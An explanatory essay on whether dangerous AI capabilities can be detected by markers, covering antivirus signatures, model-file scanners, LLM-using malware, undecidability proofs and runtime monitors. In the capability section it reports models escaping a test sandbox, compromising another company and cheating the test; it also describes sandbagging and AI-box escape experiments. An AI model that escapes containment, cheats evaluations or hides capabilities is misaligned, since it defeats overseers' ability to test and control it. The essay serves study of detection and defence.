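# Can dangerous AI capabilities be identified by a detectable marker?

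## What would count as a marker of a dangerous capability?

A marker is an observable feature of an AI system's code, internal numbers, activity or behaviour that people take as a sign of a dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause or substantially help to cause severe harm, such as skill at cyber attack or at helping someone make a biological weapon. The search for markers rests on the intuition that an algorithm that can do serious harm must differ somewhere from a harmless one, and that a scanner that checked the right part of the system would find the difference. Antivirus software already works roughly this way, comparing files with byte patterns from known malicious code.

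People want such a marker for different jobs. Developers want to screen a model before release and hold it back if the marker turns up. Legislators and companies want a category they can attach duties to. For example, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe risk thresholds, often tied to test results, that serve as early warnings or red lines. They also call for tools that trace the origin of harmful models already in circulation, since anyone can copy a model once its files are public. Screening is harder than tracing because it has to recognise a danger nobody has seen before, not just a copy of something already identified.

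### Programs, networks and their parts

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that a patient reader can follow line by line. Most current AI systems have no such list for the tasks they perform. Developers train a model on examples instead of writing out how to do each task, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. The result is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a learned number, called a weight, that sets its strength.

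A unit with two inputs might have the weights 0.5 and −1. Given the inputs 8 and 3, it computes 0.5 × 8 − 1 × 3 = 1 and passes 1 to the next layer. Given 2 and 3, it computes −2, and in many networks a unit passes on 0 instead of a negative number. The weights are the same in both cases. The 1 and the 0 are activations, the intermediate numbers that a network produces while it processes a particular input. A large model has billions of weights, and no line in the file that stores them corresponds to "break into a server" as a line of an ordinary program might.

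A prompt is the input, usually text, that a user gives a model. Before anyone prompts a model, it goes through pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset, such as a set of radiological images. It can be very cheap by comparison. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger models. So a clean result for a model in January may not hold for a version fine-tuned in February.

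### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is how likely the system is to use a capability in a given way. For example, a locksmith can open a neighbour's front door but almost certainly will not.

The distinction between capability and propensity matters because a model can be worrying in one and fine in the other. Carter Musheno's guide for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user, which is dangerous even though it behaves as its user intends. Another model may break rules while trying to be helpful and pose no great danger. A single incident can also involve both capability and propensity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of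 another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models had the capability to break in and the propensity to use it against a company outside the test.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which helps companies comply with the AI Act, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities. It lists fourteen capabilities as possible sources of risk, including offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight. It lists ten propensities separately, including a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Another list covers affordances, meaning the tools, access and circumstances that surround a model.

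The two also call for different measurements, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show why with some simple mathematics. For a capability, more is always better. If θ is the model's level of ability, b the difficulty of a task and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, the standard formula is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

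where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and its chances only rise from there. With a propensity, both too much and too little can spoil the result. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

which gives a hill between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their illustration is a model with a liking for red that must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the slightest preference for red leads to the wrong choice; if the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger preference does no damage.

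To test this, they wrote questions easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect the model's propensities and not a lack of skill, and they pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of each propensity. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The propensities were mild (red against blue, risk aversion, introversion, answering beyond one's knowledge), so the experiment supports the measurement method more than any claim about dangerous tendencies.

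*PropensityBench* (2025) comes closer to dangerous capabilities. It tests how readily models take unsafe actions in areas such as biology and cyber security. Across models, it found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability, though it measured capability using people's votes on chatbots' answers on the site LMArena, which are only a rough proxy. Still, it would be a mistake to infer how readily a model will act unsafely from how capable it is, or to treat a detector of bad behaviour as a detector of ability.

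A model can have a capability without showing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "competence" for having a capability and "performance" for displaying it successfully. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more formal definition, in which a capability is present if the model's average score over a range of queries and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and is robust to small changes in wording. A capability that a model does not show may be latent, in which case better prompting or adjusting the model's activations can bring it out, or absent, in which case only further training can supply it.

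An average score seems a poor guide to danger, though. Suppose a model completes a harmful task once in fifty tries. Its average score of 2% might well fall below the baseline, but someone who can run it fifty times and check the results has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent.

### Where a marker could sit

A scanner needs something to look at, and proposals differ mostly in what that is.

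| Place | What a checker looks for | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | A signature: a fixed pattern, usually a byte sequence, known from earlier malicious code | The file |
| Input command | A trigger: a word, phrase or condition that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show | A way to send prompts, and for some methods the weights |
| Weights | A pattern in the learned numbers | The weights |
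| Activations | A pattern in the intermediate numbers while the model processes a prompt | A running copy open to inspection |
| Behaviour under test | A score on tasks chosen to show the ability | A way to send prompts |
| Training compute | A total of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP, above some line | The developer's records, or an estimate |
| Identity of the file | A match with a model that somebody has already found dangerous | The file and a register of known models |

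Which markers an evaluator can look for depends largely on their access to the model. Black-box access means being able only to send prompts and read answers, while white-box access also includes inspecting weights and activations. Companies that sell a model as an online service normally give the public only black-box access. Under the EU code, signatories should give evaluation teams more access where appropriate, including to activations and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

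### Form and effect

A signature is a feature of form, meaning what a program's text looks like, while a feature of effect is what the program does when it runs. One program may double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two. The effect is identical, but a scanner that checks only for the first program's text will miss the second. The same text can also have different effects depending on where it runs. A short program that deletes every file in a folder is housekeeping on its owner's computer and sabotage on a stranger's.

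Weights are also form, even though they are numbers, not words. A test score is evidence of effect, but only for the inputs the testers tried.

Some critics think the danger often lies outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing emails, which lure the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model that writes the email has no access to. They argue that the only way to make a model refuse to write any phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

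If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, inspecting a model could not separate its harmful uses from its harmless ones. That is a strong argument against a marker of *misuse*, but a weaker one against a marker of *capability*, because testers can find out whether a model can write a persuasive, tailored email without knowing who will send it. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept something like this, since they want testers to look for early warning of new abilities, such as automating a whole attack from scanning social media profiles to hiding the traces. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the modest position that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting.

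McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in a particular setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads with certain speed limits, whereas work on the most advanced AI models typically asks what a model might do apart from any specific application. A marker inside the model belongs to this second, "upstream" approach. It can show at most that the model has an ability. How much harm follows also depends on who has the model and what other resources they have.

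### What a good marker must do

A good marker would be present in every dangerous case, absent from harmless ones, and costly to remove without losing the capability.

The first two demands conflict. A scanner could catch every dangerous model by flagging all models, or avoid every false alarm by flagging none, but either way it would be useless. Judging a scanner therefore takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless models it flags. A dangerous model that it passes is a false negative. Sensitivity is harder to establish because nobody has a complete collection of dangerous models to test a scanner on. Casper and colleagues judge that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, so passing them does not show that a model is harmless.

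The demand that a marker be hard to remove has no real counterpart in medicine, because nobody alters a tumour to hide it from a scan. People who spread harmful software do alter it to avoid detection. They can change a file name in a second because the software doesn't depend on it. If a feature is part of how a capability works, removing it should damage the capability. A high score on a hard hacking task is good evidence of the skill, since a model without it can succeed only by luck or by cheating. But a model with the skill can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and this removes the marker without removing the capability.

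### Rare dangers and false alarms

When dangerous models are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. In an invented example, 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous, and a scanner has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, would be correct.

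In general, if p is the share of dangerous models, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The scanner's quality is measured by s and f, but p can outweigh both in determining how often its alarms are right. If 1 model in 10 were dangerous, about 91% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. The scanner might therefore be useful to an inspector who examines a short list of suspect models, but produce too many false alarms for a website that checks every upload. For half its alarms to be correct at the original rate of 1 dangerous model in 1,000, the scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of its current rate.

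A second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, and the inspector acted only on models that both had flagged, about 90% of the alarms would be right. However, the inspector would miss about 10 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 5. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two scanners that look at the same feature will tend to err on the same models, and then the second one adds little.

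## How well can harmful code be recognised by its signature?

Antivirus software is the longest-running test of the idea that harmful code carries a recognisable mark. The first marks it used were signatures, which worked well against the first viruses.

A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes how antivirus companies, including his employer Symantec, detected early viruses. A researcher analysed an infected file and picked out a sequence of bytes, the small units in which computers store files, that every copy of the virus contained and other programs did not. This sequence, called a signature, was added to a list in the antivirus program, which searched each program on a customer's computer for every signature on the list. If it found a match, it reported an infection. If it found none, it reported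 that the file was clean, although the file could still contain a virus that had no signature because no researcher had seen it yet.

One sample of a virus was enough to catch every copy because the copies were identical. Almost all of these viruses also took control at the point where the infected program started, so a scanner could follow the program's instructions from there and skip the rest of the file.

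The length of the signature also mattered. Nachenberg reports that as signatures got shorter, scanners became more likely to flag a clean program as harmful. A byte has 256 possible values, so in random data a signature of n bytes appears at any given position with probability 1/256ⁿ. For ten bytes, that is less than one in a trillion trillion. False matches are more likely in real programs, which aren't random and often share short stretches of code even when they are unrelated.

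### When the code varies

Virus writers then made viruses whose code differed from copy to copy, so exact matching failed against them. According to Nachenberg, some could take billions of billions of billions of forms, far too many for any list of signatures.

Antivirus companies responded by running the suspicious file in an emulator, a simulated computer where it could do no damage. Many of the variable viruses had a fixed core that they had to restore before they could do anything. Once a virus had done this in the emulator, the scanner could search the simulated memory for the core's signature. This also cut false alarms, because the scanner was again matching something that stayed the same.

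Nachenberg estimates that emulating each program for five minutes would have caught almost all of these viruses, but customers would not have put up with the wait. Most of their files were clean, so the scanner had to decide when to stop emulating each one. He compares that decision to a problem that Alan Turing proved no program can always solve.

Heuristics are rules about what suspicious code tends to look like. Some companies wrote a separate detector for each difficult virus, which checked whether a file's instructions resembled the kind that virus produced. Nachenberg considers these detectors especially prone to false alarms because legitimate programs can look similar. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more recent case in which a malicious installer posing as a recipe finder reached more than 50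 organisations. Initial file checks missed it, but Palo Alto's software detected that few other programs in the organisation came from the same publisher and that the file's contents looked almost random, a sign of compression or encryption. Many legitimate programs are compressed, and many come from obscure publishers, so either rule alone would flag a lot of harmless files.

Behavioural detection monitors what a program does. FunkSec, a family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), switches off the built-in Windows antivirus and deletes backup copies. These actions are harder to disguise than a string of bytes because the attack depends on them. However, administrators sometimes do both for good reasons, and neither action can be detected until the program is running.

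A learned classifier is a model trained on files that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It can recognise a harmful file that matches no signature. It gives each new file a score, and the company chooses the score at which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more malware but also causes more false alarms.

### Model files that carry code

The same problem now arises with AI model files. Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download, scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository (the folder that holds a model), according to its *Malware Scanning* page. But some model files need a more specialised check.

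The trouble comes from pickle, a format for saving Python objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) explains that a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and that those instructions can call almost any Python function. One such function runs operating system commands. An attacker can therefore publish a model that takes over a computer as soon as the user loads it.

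Scanners for pickle files mostly check the names of the functions a file calls against a denylist of functions known to be dangerous or an allowlist of functions known to be safe. According to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), Hugging Face's scanner grades functions by colour. It marks a function that executes arbitrary text as code in red, and one from a common AI library in a less severe colour.

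In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three such scanners with their own on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. The error rates cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
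| Fickling | An allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Simulated loading, then a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The lists do badly because attacks and ordinary models can use the same functions. For example, attackers can use a common Python function that looks up a part of an object by name, but popular image-recognition models also use it when they load normally. Among some 10,000 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, Hugging Face had labelled 21 files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

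DITTO goes back to using an emulator, which works through the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones and records what each suspicious function would have done. It passes the relevant part of the record to a language model, which judges whether the file is loading a model or carrying out an attack. DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with roughly 0.2 for the other scanners. When Qin and colleagues gave the language model the whole record, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

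DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of language model. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that did things like print a message and caused no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. I am wary of reading much into the perfect score, since the same team built the scanner and the benchmark.

The benchmark also contains a much higher proportion of malicious files than a real website would. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that a three-month scan of a copy of Hugging Face's collection found 91 malicious models, 76 of them in pickle formats. The paper's percentages imply that the collection held roughly 650,000 models, so about 1 in 7,000 was malicious, not counting any the scan missed. At that rate, even DITTO would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one, and PickleScan about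 2,000.

Figures from companies that sell scanners are hard to interpret for the same reason. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) counts 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, but an issue is not a confirmed attack. JFrog claims its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms that other scanners raise on Hugging Face, but in tests in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), the scanner labelled harmless models "Unsafe" just because they contained a layer with custom code.

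Kellas and colleagues tested other approaches on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. A tool that monitored each file as it loaded raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the malicious models, because its list of suspicious actions was too short. A restricted loader, which blocks any function not on an allowlist, stopped all 84 malicious models but also blocked 95 harmless ones. PickleBall, their own loader, uses a library's source code to determine which functions that library's models should need. It also stopped all 84 malicious models, but blocked 51 harmless ones.

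A simpler solution is a format that can't store code, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a little information about how to arrange them, so loading it doesn't run instructions from the file. Kellas and colleagues note that it is considered secure after independent audits. Still, 9.3% of the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues examined contained pickle files, and developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one.

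These measures protect the person who opens the file, but they don't show whether the model has dangerous capabilities. A model skilled at cyber attack can be stored in a clean safetensors file, and a malicious pickle file may contain only a weak image classifier.

### Prompts and keys inside malware

Some malware now uses a language model while it runs. This weakens signatures, since the harmful commands may not exist until the model writes them. But the malware has to connect to the model, and that can leave traces in the file, such as the prompt or an access key. An access key is a password-like string that identifies the customer to the AI company.

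In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describe how they searched for both. Keys from a given AI company share a recognisable structure, so the researchers wrote rules that matched it and ran them over a year of files from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. They found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key by accident, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key on its own is a poor sign of malware.

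Prompts are more informative because they describe the task the program gives the model. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched for text structured like a prompt and had a language model judge whether its purpose was malicious. They found MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. They think it may be the earliest known malware of this kind, though The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

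Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with AI features, three seen in real operations and two experimental. One of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, was the first malware the group saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a Russian state-backed hacking group, used it against Ukraine. It contained prompts for getting a publicly available coding model to generate commands that collect documents and system information. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a newer case, PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones. It carries a fixed prompt, but its operators can change its keys after installation, so a search for a known key may fail.

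How common such malware is depends on what one counts. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* reports more than 1,000 malicious programs on VirusTotal that contact language-model services, though some use AI only as bait. Unit 42 collected 405 samples connected to AI but found only 12 of them on its customers' machines, where its existing products flagged all 12. That is mildly reassuring, but Unit 42 sells those products, and its data from customers' machines end in June 2025. Its descriptions of the 12 also don't mention any that consult a language model while running. Most involve code written with AI help or malware disguised as an AI product, so they are weak evidence about programs like PROMPTSTEAL.

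Even a reliable search for prompts would find only programs that *use* a model for harm. The model that PROMPTSTEAL queried also writes code for ordinary programmers, and the malware's file doesn't show what else that model can do.

### The same program with different weights

The code a scanner can read in an AI model is mostly the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. That program can be identical for a dangerous model and a harmless one.

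The small unit from the previous section, with weights of 0.5 and −1, passed on 1 for the inputs 8 and 3. Changing the weights to −0.5 and 1 makes it pass on 0 for the same inputs, without changing any of the program's instructions.

A large model repeats steps of multiplication and addition billions of times. If two models have the same design but one has learned to break into servers and the other to translate recipes, they differ in their weights, and the same program can run both. A signature taken from that program would match both models or neither. Running the models in an emulator would not distinguish them by their instructions either, because both would do the same sorts of multiplication and addition with different numbers.

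## Can any algorithm decide whether a program is dangerous?

Someone can rewrite a harmful program's text without changing its effect, so an ideal scanner would judge a program by what it does. No such scanner can be right about every program. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Whether a file contains the word *delete* is decidable, but whether a program will ever delete a file is not, at least for programs with unlimited time and memory.

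### A program that runs its own detector

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, argued that defending against viruses is infeasible in large classes of computer systems. *Cure of Computer Viruses*, a page on his website, contains the short program on which the argument turns. It works like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D stops after a finite time and outputs "virus" if the program would infect other programs, and "not a virus" if it wouldn't.
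2. Write a new program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that contains a copy of D and can reproduce its own text.
3. When CV starts, it runs D on the text of CV. If the output is "not a virus", CV infects other programs. If the output is "virus", CV does nothing more.
4. If D outputs "virus", CV infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D outputs "not a virus", CV spreads, so D is wrong again.

The argument applies to any D that a computer can run, whether D is a list of signatures or a neural network. Keeping D secret would make it harder for an attacker to write CV, but it wouldn't make D perfect, because the proof requires only that CV could exist.

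The two possible mistakes are not equally bad, though. Flagging CV would be a false positive, but CV contains code for infecting other programs, and few users would mind losing it. A detector could flag everything that looks like CV and never let it spread. So Cohen's argument shows that D must make a mistake, but the mistake need not be serious.

### From halting to harm

Cohen's trick descends from one that Alan Turing used in the 1930s on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans describes two natural attempts to solve it. One is to run the program and wait, but a program still running after a million steps might stop at step 1,000,001. The other is to watch for a repeat of the computer's complete state, since a program that returns to exactly the same state will loop forever.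 However, a program can also run forever without repeating a state, for example by writing more and more zeros into an unlimited memory.

Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Given any proposed halting checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, loops forever if the output is "halts", and stops if the output is "runs forever", so the checker is wrong about that program.

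A problem can be proved undecidable by reduction, which means showing that a solution to it would also solve a problem already known to be undecidable. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied this method to detecting harmful programs. They take any program T and input I and build a second program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then carries out an action that harms people. HaltHarm reaches that action only if T halts, so a perfect harm detector could be used to determine whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so no algorithm can be a perfect harm detector.

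The reduction works only if T is isolated from the outside world. Otherwise T might itself do harm and then run forever, and the detector would correctly output "harmful" even though T never halts. Evans fixes this in his version for viruses by redirecting any changes T makes to a temporary copy of the files, which the computer deletes afterwards.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far cleverer than any human, because it could run any program. This conclusion depends heavily on their definition of containment, which requires a control strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A safeguard that stopped every harmful run and a few harmless ones would not meet this definition. Most people would still call that containment, and the proof doesn't rule it out.

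Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends the result beyond harm to show that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The proof resembles the HaltHarm reduction in that it constructs a program that runs T first and then does something that has the property in question.

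Rice's original theorem concerns the results programs return, but a program can do harm without returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) therefore prove a version for the sequence of actions a program carries out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a policy allows some sequences and forbids others, and depends only on the sequence, then here also no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program complies.

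### Does Rice's theorem cover danger?

Alfonseca and colleagues describe Rice's theorem as covering "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited memory tape. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that this is false. Having exactly twelve states, for example, is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by counting. Rice's theorem covers only the traits Fox calls semantic, which are shared by all machines that compute the same function. Fox calls all other traits syntactic.

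Fox thinks many of the traits people care about are syntactic. He argues that intelligence depends partly on speed, because nobody would have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. Two machines can give the same answers at different speeds. He makes a similar argument about containment. One machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give the same harmless answer as a machine that never handled the secret. Anyone watching the first machine's memory could have read the secret before it was erased. If containment means never exposing secrets in this way, it is a syntactic trait, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether an algorithm can recognise it.

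Fox is right about the theorem, but this helps in building a detector less than it seems to because, as he accepts, syntactic traits can be undecidable too. One example is the trait of being harmful *and* having an even number of characters. It is syntactic because adding a space to a program can remove it without changing what the program does. But an algorithm that recognised this trait could be used to recognise harm in any program, by adding a space to programs of odd length before checking them.

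The reduction from halting to harm doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, so correcting the theorem doesn't invalidate the reduction when harm consists of what a machine does. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable if one judges it by outputs alone. A rule about secrets in memory wouldn't obviously change this, because HaltHarm could follow the rule while it runs T and break it only afterwards.

He even suspects that containment in his own sense is undecidable, partly because of informal experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI, talked three out of five human gatekeepers into letting him out. These experiments are evidence that people are gullible, but they don't show what algorithms can decide.

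### What watching a program can confirm

A detector must catch dangerous programs and clear safe ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that catching the dangerous ones is easier. He imagines a gatekeeper who receives programs from an AI assistant and applies the rule "never open the safe", where opening the safe stands for any forbidden operation. The gatekeeper may read the code and run it for as long as he likes, but he must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

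The evidence of a violation can be a single number, the step at which the safe opens, because anyone can run the program that far and check. A thousand uneventful steps don't show that a program is safe, because the safe might open at the next one. Some programs are easy to clear, such as one with no instruction for opening the safe, but not every safe program can have checkable evidence of its safety. If every one did, the gatekeeper could search for evidence of safety and evidence of a violation at the same time, and would always find one or the other. That would decide the question for every program, which is impossible.

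Pérez-Acle's best example uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program takes the even numbers in order:

- 4 = 2 + 2, so go on.
- 6 = 3 + 3, so go on.
- 8 = 3 + 5, so go on.
- If some number has no such pair, open the safe.

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the program will eventually reach a counterexample and open the safe. If the conjecture is true, the program will run forever and do nothing else. Proving that the program is harmless therefore means proving the conjecture, which mathematicians have not managed to do, although they know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Nobody can say for certain whether the program is harmless, even though it is only a few lines long and contains nothing hidden.

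Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and it passed every test. He also ran a control program that opens the safe if it finds a square of one million or more. The test caught it at step 1,001.

Undecidability means that no single algorithm is right about *all* programs. The term does not apply to the Goldbach program alone, because that program is either safe or unsafe, and so one of two trivial algorithms, "always answer safe" and "always answer unsafe", is right about it.

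Other rules are harder to check than "never open the safe". One of Pérez-Acle's rules is that a program must not leak a secret, so it must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Suppose it publishes a 0 after receiving the first memo and has so far published nothing after receiving the second. It may be leaking or just slow. Another rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer. A finite record covers only some of the customers, and one who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow. For both rules, no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance.

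### What a time limit changes

If programs have to stop after a fixed number of steps, the question becomes decidable. Running a program for an hour in an isolated environment shows whether it opens the safe within that hour.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper who is always right can judge every program much faster than by running it for about the whole time limit, even by reading the code. The proof, a timed version of Cohen's, uses a program that runs the gatekeeper's checking method on itself. The program opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and there is time left, and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so any early verdict is wrong.

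He tested this with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, writing a program to defeat each checker at each limit. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was always right. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit and one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, were wrong every time.

Real computers have finite memory, and this gives them a kind of time limit as well. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it is in a loop and will do nothing new. In principle, then, one can always settle the question by waiting long enough. But Evans points out that even the simplest computers on sale have at least 16 kilobytes of memory. That is 131,072 bits, so the number of states has about 39,000 digits. (Evans puts it at 81 digits, which is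 far too low.)

To see how often these difficulties arise in programs that nobody designed to cause them, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them opened the safe. The table shows how many of the unsafe 24-instruction programs passed tests of different lengths.

| Length of test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
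| 32 steps | 0.2% |

A 64-step test missed only two programs of any length, and a 128-step test missed none. Most unsafe programs opened the safe within the first few steps. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

This is encouraging, but he left out programs whose true status he couldn't establish, and those may well include the hard cases. The result is also more reassuring about accidents than about attacks, since a program written to wait 129 steps before doing anything would pass all of these tests.

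### Filtering text and stopping actions

Companies often put a filter between a language model and its users. Amer and colleagues call such a filter exact if it blocks every output that a policy forbids and passes all others. They prove that if a model can produce any finite string of text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. Conversely, an exact filter decides the policy, because every string is a possible output and the filter correctly blocks or passes each one.

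A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but a policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, as is one that forbids exactly the programs that would carry out a harmful action. For an undecidable policy, every filter wrongly allows or blocks infinitely many strings, so a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted strings.

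A safeguard that watches a program while it runs can do better. Suppose a monitor can check each action before it happens and stop it. To enforce "never open the safe", the monitor lets the program run until its next action would open the safe, then stops the program. The monitor doesn't have to predict anything. Amer and colleagues show that it blocks every forbidden action and never interferes with a program that follows the rule.

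The same monitor would work on HaltHarm. It would let T run for any length of time and step in only if the harmful action came next. So the undecidability of harm doesn't imply that a dangerous machine is uncontainable, even on the strict definition that Alfonseca and colleagues use. Their argument assumes that harming people is an explicit operation in the machine's language, and a monitor can intercept an explicit operation.

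Real harm rarely comes as a single labelled operation, and "dangerous" is a vague word. The monitor also has to observe everything the program does. Sometimes the harm lies in the content of a message, as when an AI system emails somebody a malicious program. The monitor then has to assess the attachment before it is sent, which Amer and colleagues prove is as hard as the filter's task. A second monitor on the recipient's computer can stop the attachment's actions there, but the sender has no control over whether one is running.

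### Why a fixed neural network differs

All these proofs concern programs that can run for any length of time. A neural network with fixed weights and a maximum input length performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations for each piece of text it produces, so it always stops if its answers also have a maximum length. It is a finite function, meaning that one could in principle list every input and what the network does with it in a table. Any question that one can settle by going through the table is decidable.

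The table would be absurdly large. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of 1,000 tokens is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

A computer that tried a billion billion inputs per second for ten billion years would get through about 3 × 10³⁵ of them.

Even the full table might not be enough, because if the model writes programs, somebody still has to work out which of them are harmful. There are only finitely many outputs up to a given length, so a correct list of the harmful ones exists. But Amer and colleagues show that when the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce a correct decision method for every length. Such an algorithm could be used to decide the policy for outputs of any length, which would contradict its undecidability.

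The network may also be only one part of a larger system. Amer and colleagues note that idealised models with unlimited external memory can carry out any computation. An AI agent that saves notes to files and reads them later is therefore closer to an ordinary program than the network alone, and the earlier proofs become relevant again if the agent's memory and running time are unlimited.

### Decidable but slow

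Between going through every input and getting the answer at a glance, there might be some clever method that is fast enough to use. Complexity theory studies whether such methods exist. A central problem in the field is satisfiability: given a formula made of true-or-false variables, is there a way to set the variables so that the whole formula is true? For example,

(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀

is true if x₀ is false and x₁ is true. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every formula. Satisfiability belongs to a group of problems called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

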